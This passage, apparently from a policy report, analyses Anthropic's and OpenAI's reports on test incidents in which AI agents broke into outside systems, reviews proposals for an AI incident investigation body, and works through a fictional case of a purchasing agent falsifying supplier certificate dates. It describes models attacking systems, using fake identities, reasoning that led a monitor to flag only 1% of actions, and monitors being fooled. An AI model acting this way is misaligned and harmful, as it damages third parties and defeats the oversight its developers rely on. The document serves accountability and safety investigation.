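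The research model's result removed the main reassurance from July, because the model's decision to stop now looks like luck. Anthropic cautions that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but the company does not know whether this model would have.

Other results support the original diagnosis. The research model gave up readily once someone offered it a way out, and Opus 4.7 mostly respected a clear prohibition. A few more sentences in the instructions might have prevented both attacks. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that every exercise can be solved, and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". But instructions may not be enough for Mythos 5, whose original run lasted more than 1,800 actions. When researchers had just reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped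 at once in 90% of reruns, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Anthropic also compared models in a new simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Since all of them faced the same exercise, the differences must come largely from the models. The exact percentages are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that called the exercise a simulation was correct. The result also makes the newer models look better, and Anthropic would want customers to use those.

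Anthropic relied on AI graders for much of this work and could not check all their judgments by hand. Those judgments can be wrong. One of Anthropic's own monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about half. The AI analysts in the OpenAI investigation also tended to accept an agent's point of view. An investigator could guard against this by having a second reader judge the actions without seeing the agent's explanations.

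### A choice made in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, but it disclosed a decision that had probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first learned partly from exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left those exercises out of the second version's training and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions.

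The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic expected customers to prefer it and released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.

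Anthropic's organisational incentives help explain the misalignment in this case. The company wanted a product people would like using, and the evidence of harm to safety was weak enough to set aside. An investigator who asked only whether the model or the test was at fault would miss this. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the information, but it did not say who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

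### How Anthropic found the fourth incident

For the July report, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found the January incident among them. In July, it had dated the earliest incidents to April.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and Anthropic decided what counted as similar severity. The prospect of outside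 scrutiny had exposed one gap before METR reported anything.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes another incident, not included in the four, in which Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access in this case, so an accidental connection cannot explain the incident.

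### Whose account is missing

Anthropic trained the models, ordered the tests and wrote the instructions, while Irregular built the environments. Irregular's part would look smaller if investigators found that the models were misaligned, but it could lose business with other developers if they blamed the test arrangements. Irregular would have good reason to point out that Anthropic's own software stopped Opus 4.6 from quitting and that Anthropic's instructions set no limits.

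In July, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies but didn't explain who had misunderstood what. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. The September report doesn't name Irregular or give any of its findings. It describes the proximate cause as a configuration error in "a third-party evaluation environment". This may be accurate, but readers cannot tell how Irregular would describe the same error.

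The companies whose systems the models entered also have a stake. Anthropic tried to contact the first three on July 27. The two it reached had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published the July report. By September it had notified everyone affected. It has kept their names out of its reports, perhaps at their request, so the public knows about the damage mainly from Anthropic, whose models caused it. The July report mentions Opus 4.7's access to several hundred rows of data but not the deleted account, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

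These companies may also have evidence that Anthropic lacks. Opus 4.7 found signs that others had already been inside the system it attacked, including a user called "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left these signs. The company that owns the system might be able to use its logs to trace where they came from.

Outsiders have been able to check a little of Anthropic's account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could analyse it. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), reports that a member of an online group that tracks AI agents had independently identified the malicious package.

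The first diagnosis has persisted. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry dated September 1, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Even after the September report, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of how the models reached the internet, but it omits what they did there.

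### The agreement with METR

In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could run the models involved. By September 9, the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Anthropic promised access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms look broader than OpenAI's, which limited METR to a list of questions and fixed dates. Anthropic did not say whether the final agreement lets METR run the models.

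The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it could still refuse an extension. Anthropic did not announce a start date, or say who controls publication and what Anthropic may redact.

METR's other work at Anthropic does not settle those questions, because the terms have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. In October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions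 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Redactions can matter a great deal even when the company has no veto. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

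METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December 2026, so the public had only Anthropic's diagnosis. Eight weeks from the September announcement was November 4, but the work may have started later or both sides may have extended it.

Some critics would give METR's report little weight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. But it has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds.

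The point about authority is harder to answer, and it also applies to the other organisations involved. Anthropic can open its own records to METR, but it has not mentioned access to Irregular's staff or to the logs of the companies its models entered. METR would have to ask for that access and could not compel anyone to grant it.

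## Proposals for a public AI investigation body

A public body could compel evidence, which METR cannot do, but only if a legislature gave it that power. Most of the proposals that followed the incidents of 2026 do not include such a power. They would require developers to report incidents or hire auditors, or let an official shut down a model, but few would send anyone to find out why an incident happened.

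### The July letters and the official response

In July 2026, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a coalition that wrote to the Trump administration about the attack on Hugging Face. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, the coalition asked for an independent investigation, with help from independent auditors, to establish how the breach happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. It also wanted the White House to use the findings to develop a clear process for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

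Dozens of organisations signed a second letter on July 31, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), asking Congress to investigate the incident itself and to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed this letter, so the two requests were compatible. Both requests concerned a single incident, and neither was for a permanent investigation body.

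Public Citizen also argued in its letter that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made" about the model, the test and the safeguards. That was reasonable for campaigners to argue, and OpenAI's own report later supported much of it. But an investigator would have had to leave the question of cause open, because the agents' behaviour turned out to matter as well.

The administration does not appear to have opened the investigation the coalition wanted, and most of the official response came from Congress. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent OpenAI a fairly friendly letter on July 31. He wrote that he looked forward to working with industry to understand the limits of security guardrails and make testing more secure.

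In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, took a harsher tone and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He complained that the company had redacted many important details and gave it until October 1 to answer his questions and hand over documents (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*). His letter also went beyond the breach to cite experts' warnings about existential risk (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

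Democrats and Republicans sent OpenAI separate questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter published by his office (2026) that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Representative Greg Casar made a similar objection to the METR and Redwood inquiry, writing in a letter from his office that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not the same as public release.

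Congress has some advantages as an investigator because its committees already exist, they can issue subpoenas, and no company sets their terms of reference. However, a subcommittee on disaster management lacks engineers who can work through a thousand long transcripts, and its chairman can drop the subject or lose the chairmanship at the next election. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reported the view that the inquiry was "only a start".

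Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall's subpoena to OpenAI also compels evidence (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*). But his office could establish whether the company broke the law in Alabama without explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

### Duties to report under existing law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. When a developer must report, the report goes to the state, not the public.

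Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong and had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt, so a bill with more requirements might not have become law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it is not designed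 to explain what caused a particular incident. None of the three states has set up a body like the NTSB to do that.

European Union law comes closer to granting a power to investigate. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system must report a serious incident and then investigate it. Before telling the authorities, the company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles the NTSB's rule on preserving wreckage. For general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help.

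The EU has difficulty deciding which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly describe the attack on Hugging Face. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with particular uses and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office also enforces the Act, so developers that explain their mistakes to the office are talking to an authority that can fine them.

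Part of the difficulty is that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper adopted a working definition that includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. A law that applied only after deaths would exclude most of what investigators have so far been able to learn from.

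### The federal bills

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened.

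The bill's definition is broader than California's. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control qualifies even if nobody dies, and there is no minimum cost. The Canary Institute, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, read this to mean that any escape from a test environment would require a report, but asked the sponsors to define "loss of control" so that nobody could dispute the point.

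If that reading is right, the warning signs OpenAI saw in June and early July might have obliged it to report before the attack. The Claude incidents are less clear, because Anthropic's models already had an open connection and did not need to escape. The case of the lender whose agent threatened borrowers with arrest would almost certainly fall outside the definition. Even if it were covered, the bill requires developers to report, and a developer might never hear about the calls.

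Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review every report a developer sent, but the report would need to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. The Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* found no power in the Act to issue subpoenas or demand documents. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year. Other developers could learn from this that models sometimes escape, but probably not how to prevent escapes.

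Confidential reporting is still useful because it may encourage companies to report early, and a regulator that receives reports from every developer can notice patterns that no single company would see. Investigators could also use the reports to choose their cases, but the bill does not create a body to investigate incidents.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Several others are also proposals only:

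- Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would have developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Representative Moran's office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* leaves the department to decide which developers and models to cover, after consulting developers and outside experts.
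- The Secure AI Development Act is meant to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Its sponsor introduced it in the Senate on July 21 without any co-sponsors (AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026)), and it went to the Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026)).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to Representative Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

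The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board joined them in November. Congress had passed none of these by early December.

### Proposals for an investigator

Proposals for a dedicated investigator predate the incidents of 2026. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems*, based its plan on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Under the plan, developers would notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help to change their safety and security procedures. The agency would have influence over the remedy, which the NTSB lacks, but it could later find itself investigating the failure of procedures it had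 helped to write.

In a September 2026 Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) set out the fullest plan for an investigator. As quoted by Common Dreams, they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the AI systems involved, and can bring in outside experts such as METR. A single agency would handle each investigation and take priority over other agencies. Arnold had also called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents" at a panel discussion on AI containment failures, according to LawAI.

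They also offered developers some protection. Investigations would "open only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident", and the law would protect certain confidential information. The article does not define the triggers. If Congress strictly bound investigations to the incident, it could rule out the kind of evidence from other accidents that helped the NTSB explain Flight 427. It would be safer to limit what the final report can decide and let investigators follow the evidence into other incidents.

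At state level, Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, wrote a framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a scheme that exempts AI companies from certain rules while it watches how their products perform. Sipics found that the office had no clear process for responding when a product in the scheme caused harm. Under her plan, government officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together to find root causes rather than punish violations, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Companies in the scheme would pledge to publish the findings.

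The pledge is modest, but Utah has leverage that the federal government lacks. Companies join the state's scheme to get an exemption they want, so Utah could refuse to admit any company that would not sign. This would not help with an incident at a company that had never applied.

| Proposal | Who looks into the incident | Trigger | Powers | Secrecy and publication | Companies' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
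| Arnold and Llerena | One federal agency with technical staff | "Clear triggers", not defined | Compel documents and testimony | Protection for some confidential information | Provide evidence |
| Aspen framework for Utah | Officials, developers and experts together | Direct harm from generative AI | A pledge by companies in the state's scheme | Companies publish the findings | Investigate jointly |
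| Carson and Steinhauser's coalition | The administration, with independent auditors | The July attack | Not specified | Findings feed into new federal rules | Not specified |
| Public Citizen coalition | Congress | The July attack | Those Congress already has | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary reviews the developer's report | Critical safety incident | Fines and emergency orders | Confidential reports, anonymised annual summary | Report incidents and hire auditors |
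| EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system, then the authorities | Serious incident | Demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines | Reports go to the authorities | Investigate their own systems |

None of the plans in the table specifies a party system. Arnold and Llerena borrow the NTSB's subpoena power, its rules on preserving evidence and its use of outside experts, but in the published passages they give the developer and deployer no formal role in the fact-finding. Their investigators could question a developer's engineers, as the NTSB can, but those engineers would not work alongside them every day, under rules limiting what they could tell reporters and with a rival's engineers checking the same notes.

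The Utah framework is closer to a party system because developers would take part, and Sipics compared the published findings to the NTSB's reports. But StateScoop describes no stage when developers leave and officials reach their own conclusions. If developers help write the findings, the framework more closely resembles the Cyber Safety Review Board, and a company could be judging its own product. The Canary Institute also cited the NTSB, mainly for its subpoenas and its basis in law. The NTSB's way of handling self-interested experts has attracted much less attention than its power to demand evidence.

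### Regulators, auditors and evaluators inside the labs

Some people would prioritize a regulator that can stop a dangerous model. An investigation typically takes a year or more, and a developer could release several improved versions of the same model in that time. The investigator's recommendations may also produce no change, as the FAA's replies to the NTSB show. Koopman pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the federal road safety regulator, unlike the NTSB, can follow an investigation with a recall.

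The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator of this kind. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, singles out this emergency authority as unique.

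The power is meant for catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deciding whether a model presents such a risk, and when it is safe to lift the order, requires understanding the model's behaviour. A regulator therefore needs good investigations, but engineers may be less open with an official who can immediately suspend their product. Aviation deals with this by separating the regulator, the FAA, from the investigator, the NTSB. An AI board would currently have nobody to send its recommendations to, and the new Under Secretary could fill that role.

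Private auditors have a different advantage because they would know the company before anything went wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously. The verifier would have better terms than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. It could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first. The verifier would also have to disclose any material limit on its access.

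Private firms can also pay more than the government and hire faster, which matters when so few people understand the newest models. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The bill tries to control this conflict of interest with licensing rules and yearly reports from Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. Separate auditors would check each year whether large developers follow their published safety plans. They would have weaker access, since the developer could make them read records on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying.

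After a serious incident, the verifier would have a stake in the investigation's findings. Under the bill, the government could revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The verifier could avoid this by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. It would therefore be better off if investigators blamed the developer's managers than if they found that nobody had examined the model properly. The bill would also give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). That may make them more frank, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. A verifier would be valuable to the investigation as a witness or a party, but would be a poor choice to lead it.

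In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting evaluators inside the leading labs. He combined this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Evaluators who worked in a lab every day might notice problems that no reporting law would cover. In May, two months before the attack, for example, they might have asked why OpenAI's agents were using a message board. They would also know which records existed, so it would be harder for a company to leave some out.

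However, people who work in a company for years can come to see things as its staff do, and critics already complain that METR is too close to the developers. If resident evaluators had seen the message board in May and not been concerned, someone else would have to investigate why. Resident evaluators would make an outside investigation easier but could not replace it.

Voluntary inquiries are quick. OpenAI agreed terms with outside researchers eight days after disclosing the attack, and the public had a long and often unflattering report within another month, sooner than Congress could have created an agency. A company may also let its engineers talk freely to investigators it has invited, because it is a subpoena that tends to make companies send everything through their lawyers. Sipics thinks transparency is the best way to spread good practice, because companies gain trust when people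 see them being responsible.

The record outside the most famous cases is less encouraging. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures. Its organisers hoped companies would share their own incidents, since companies have the expertise to explain them, but after eight years this has not happened as they wanted. They blame fear of liability, because a record of harm can also be evidence in a lawsuit. *Congress moves at tech pace* put the number of incidents in the database at roughly 1,600 and found none that anyone with the power to ask follow-up questions had investigated.

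### The case against a new agency

Opponents of new AI agencies fear that the largest companies will come to control them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. A company like Anthropic can afford auditors, registration fees and a compliance department, but a new competitor may not be able to. Large developers also employ most of the experts a new agency would need to consult, so they could shape its rules around what they already do. Industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

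The bill partly addresses the complaint about small competitors by placing its heaviest duties only on the developers that spend the most. But every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the government could raise this threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of those models could fall outside the law entirely.

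A new law could also delay action or leave less protection than before. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules and set up the reporting system, and *Congress moves at tech pace* described the post as "an at-will appointee with no budget". The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and Representative Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The Canary Institute warned that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state laws could remain in force without them. Public Citizen's coalition had asked Congress to preserve the states' authority.

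These objections apply less to an investigator than to a regulator. A body that only establishes facts and makes recommendations cannot license one company or keep another out of the market, so a large developer would gain less by capturing it. It could still come to depend on developers' knowledge and goodwill, which is the problem the party rules are meant to control. It also would not have to wait for agreement on what a safe model is. The NTSB investigated crashes for decades while aircraft standards kept changing.

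Congress could also build on existing agencies. The NTSB is investigating how Waymo's self-driving cars behaved around school buses, and it needs no new law to do this because the cars are vehicles. A specialist in road accidents will probably understand such a case better than a general AI board would. But the attack on Hugging Face happened on servers during a software test, and no transport board would have had a reason to investigate it.

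## A party system for AI incidents, worked through on one example

A fictional incident, with invented companies, dates and numbers, can show what rules an AI board would need if it used a party system. The example assumes that Congress has given the board roughly the NTSB's powers.

A school meals company buys food from several hundred suppliers. In February its managers put an AI agent in charge of routine purchasing and tell it to cut costs by 12% by the end of June. They call this its top priority and ask it not to bother staff with minor problems. The purchasing system blocks any order from a supplier whose hygiene certificate has expired. Between March 2 and April 10, the agent enters false expiry dates for 38 suppliers so that it can buy their cheaper food. One of these suppliers phones to ask why it is still getting orders, and the company shuts the agent down. Children have eaten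 the food, but nobody has fallen ill.

The incident could have causes other than misalignment and the caterer's organisational incentives. A software integrator connected the model to the purchasing system and let the agent edit the records that the system used to check the agent's orders. When the system blocked an order, it displayed the message "enter a valid date to continue", which an agent might take as an instruction. A supplier could also have hidden commands in an emailed price list, an attack called prompt injection. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted by itself, somebody used it or somebody attacked it. The board should therefore admit companies as parties based on what they know, before it has decided what kind of incident this is.

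### Who takes part and what they sign

Using the NTSB's two conditions for party status, involvement and technical knowledge, the board might decide as follows.

| Organisation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Party | It trained the model and knows its versions and faults |
| Caterer | Party | It set the target and has the purchasing records |
| Software integrator | Party | It wrote the code between the model and the purchasing system |
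| Cloud host | Party, in the records group only | It ran the model and stored the logs |
| Suppliers | Witnesses | They know about their certificates but not about the AI system |
| Schools and parents | Board staff keep them informed | They have no technical role |
| Outside AI evaluators | The board hires them | They were not involved, so they cannot be parties |

The hardest decision is whether to make the cloud host a party. If it had only rented out computers, the board could subpoena its records without admitting it. In this case its engineers can say whether the logs are complete, so they would be useful in the investigation. But a cloud host may own part of the developer or sell competing models. The board should ask about such ties before admitting the host, and keep it out of the groups that examine the model.

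The caterer sends a database administrator and a buyer who had no part in setting the target. All three of the integrator's engineers worked on this project. The board can accept one as a representative if it also interviews him as a witness, though it should treat his account of the error message with some caution.

If the caterer's buyers have a union, the board should consider admitting it. The union would know how human buyers handled expired certificates, and whether they also felt pressure to ignore them. It would have a motive to blame the agent that took over its members' work, but a similar motive helped in the Flight 427 investigation, where the pilots' union was useful partly because it wanted to prove Boeing wrong.

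The board would bring in outside evaluators such as METR, as Arnold and Llerena proposed. This would also help METR, which could enter the developer's offices under the board's subpoena and would depend less on being invited.

Each representative makes the same commitments as in an NTSB investigation, but an AI board would need some additional ones. Representatives must not use what they learn to train or sell a model, or to negotiate with another party. They must tell the board before changing or deleting any relevant model, software or record. Their duty to hand over internal reviews must include reviews produced by an AI. They may not paste investigation material into an AI tool without the board's approval, because the tool's maker could be another party or its competitor.

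As in aviation, the board bars lawyers, insurers and press officers from taking part. It should also exclude sales staff, since the caterer's contract with the developer may be up for renewal.

### Preserving evidence that companies can delete or retrain

The board sends every party a preservation notice on the day it learns of the incident, because companies routinely delete their logs and any delay could lose evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. If the cloud host also deletes after 30 days, then on April 10 it has nothing from before March 11. The caterer's database still contains all 38 false dates, but the board cannot read the agent's reasoning for the seven it entered in the first nine days.

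Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for longer when an agent works where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as in financial decisions. A purchasing agent would probably qualify. They also describe agreements under which a developer stores none of an approved customer's data by default. Under such an agreement, the board would have 38 false dates and no transcript. The law could require the deployer to keep its own copy, but the deployer would then hold more personal information, and for longer, than it otherwise needs to.

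The notice covers the exact version of the model and its settings, the integrator's code, the database's edit history, and the managers' messages and bonus plans. For each file, the board records a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Investigators also compare the model the developer preserved with the version listed in the cloud host's logs, because a fingerprint taken in April does not prove that the same model was running in March.

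They cannot assume that the logs are accurate. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to monitor its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also see the models' planning would catch them almost immediately. In the caterer's case, a simple check is to compare the cloud host's logs with the caterer's database. The 31 false dates entered after March 10 should appear in both, with matching times.

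The developer will also want to fix the fault quickly, since other customers use the same model. It can retrain the model and replace the old version within days, whereas wreckage stays as it is until someone moves it. The board should let the developer change the live version at once, as long as the developer keeps an untouched copy that investigators can run. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to decrypt a copy of the main model in the Hugging Face attack so that the outside investigators could test it.

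The developer would have to store and guard a model that it might prefer to destroy, and keep suitable computers available to run it. In return, investigators could put the same model through the same events hundreds of times, which the NTSB cannot do with a crashed airplane.

### What the investigators need to see

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the job, including its goals, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Misreading the message about a valid date would be a cognitive error, but the integrator's wording and the developer's training might both have contributed.

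These categories cover the target in the agent's instructions, but none separately covers the managers who set it. HFACS, which aviation investigators use to classify human error, includes organisational influences and poor supervision. An AI board should include both in its own categories, or its investigators may record the 12% target as a feature of the task without asking who chose it.

Ezell and colleagues also list three kinds of information that investigators need. The last row of this table adds the management records.

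| Information | What it includes in the caterer's case | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, emails the agent read, its reasoning, and its actions with times | Cloud host and integrator |
| System documentation and access | The model version, a list of recent changes to it, the integrator's code, and a way to run the system | Developer and integrator |
| Information about tools | What the agent could edit, the error messages, and the records before and after each change | Caterer and integrator |
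| Management records | The target, the bonuses, any warnings from staff, and who was supposed to check the records | Caterer |

The list of changes matters because a developer may not know which of them caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that "had looked beneficial individually". A board that asked only for the change the developer suspected might miss such a combination.

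Investigators will need more than records to explain why the agent falsified the dates. METR addressed this problem in a July 28, 2026 post, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

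Interviews would probably come first because they take few resources and can guide the rest of the investigation. Investigators would ask the developer's staff whether other customers had reported altered records, and whether any training exercise had rewarded the model for getting past a check. They would ask the caterer's managers how they chose 12% and whether anyone had objected. A junior buyer who had objected might speak more freely under a safe space like the one in England's health investigations.

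To search the training data, the board would give an AI model a written description of what to look for, such as an agent changing a record to get an order approved, and have it label each training exercise. The relevant exercises may be rare, in which case most of those flagged could be false positives. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million exercises contain the behaviour. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 relevant exercises and about 100,000 irrelevant ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged exercises would be relevant. Investigators would need to run a stricter second search and then have people check a sample before they could say how often the developer had rewarded falsification.

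If they found such exercises, they could ask the developer to train another version without them. Fewer falsifications in that version would be good evidence that the exercises had contributed. Retraining a large model for each theory would cost too much, so the developer might repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model. Both substitutes are imperfect, because the habit may have started earlier in training or may appear only in larger models. The Decoder reports that METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fix would reliably remove the cause, and this experiment could help answer that.

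The developer's engineers would run the search and the retraining, and board investigators would choose the data and watch the work. The NTSB used a similar arrangement when it tested rudder valves at Boeing's laboratory.

### Running the incident again

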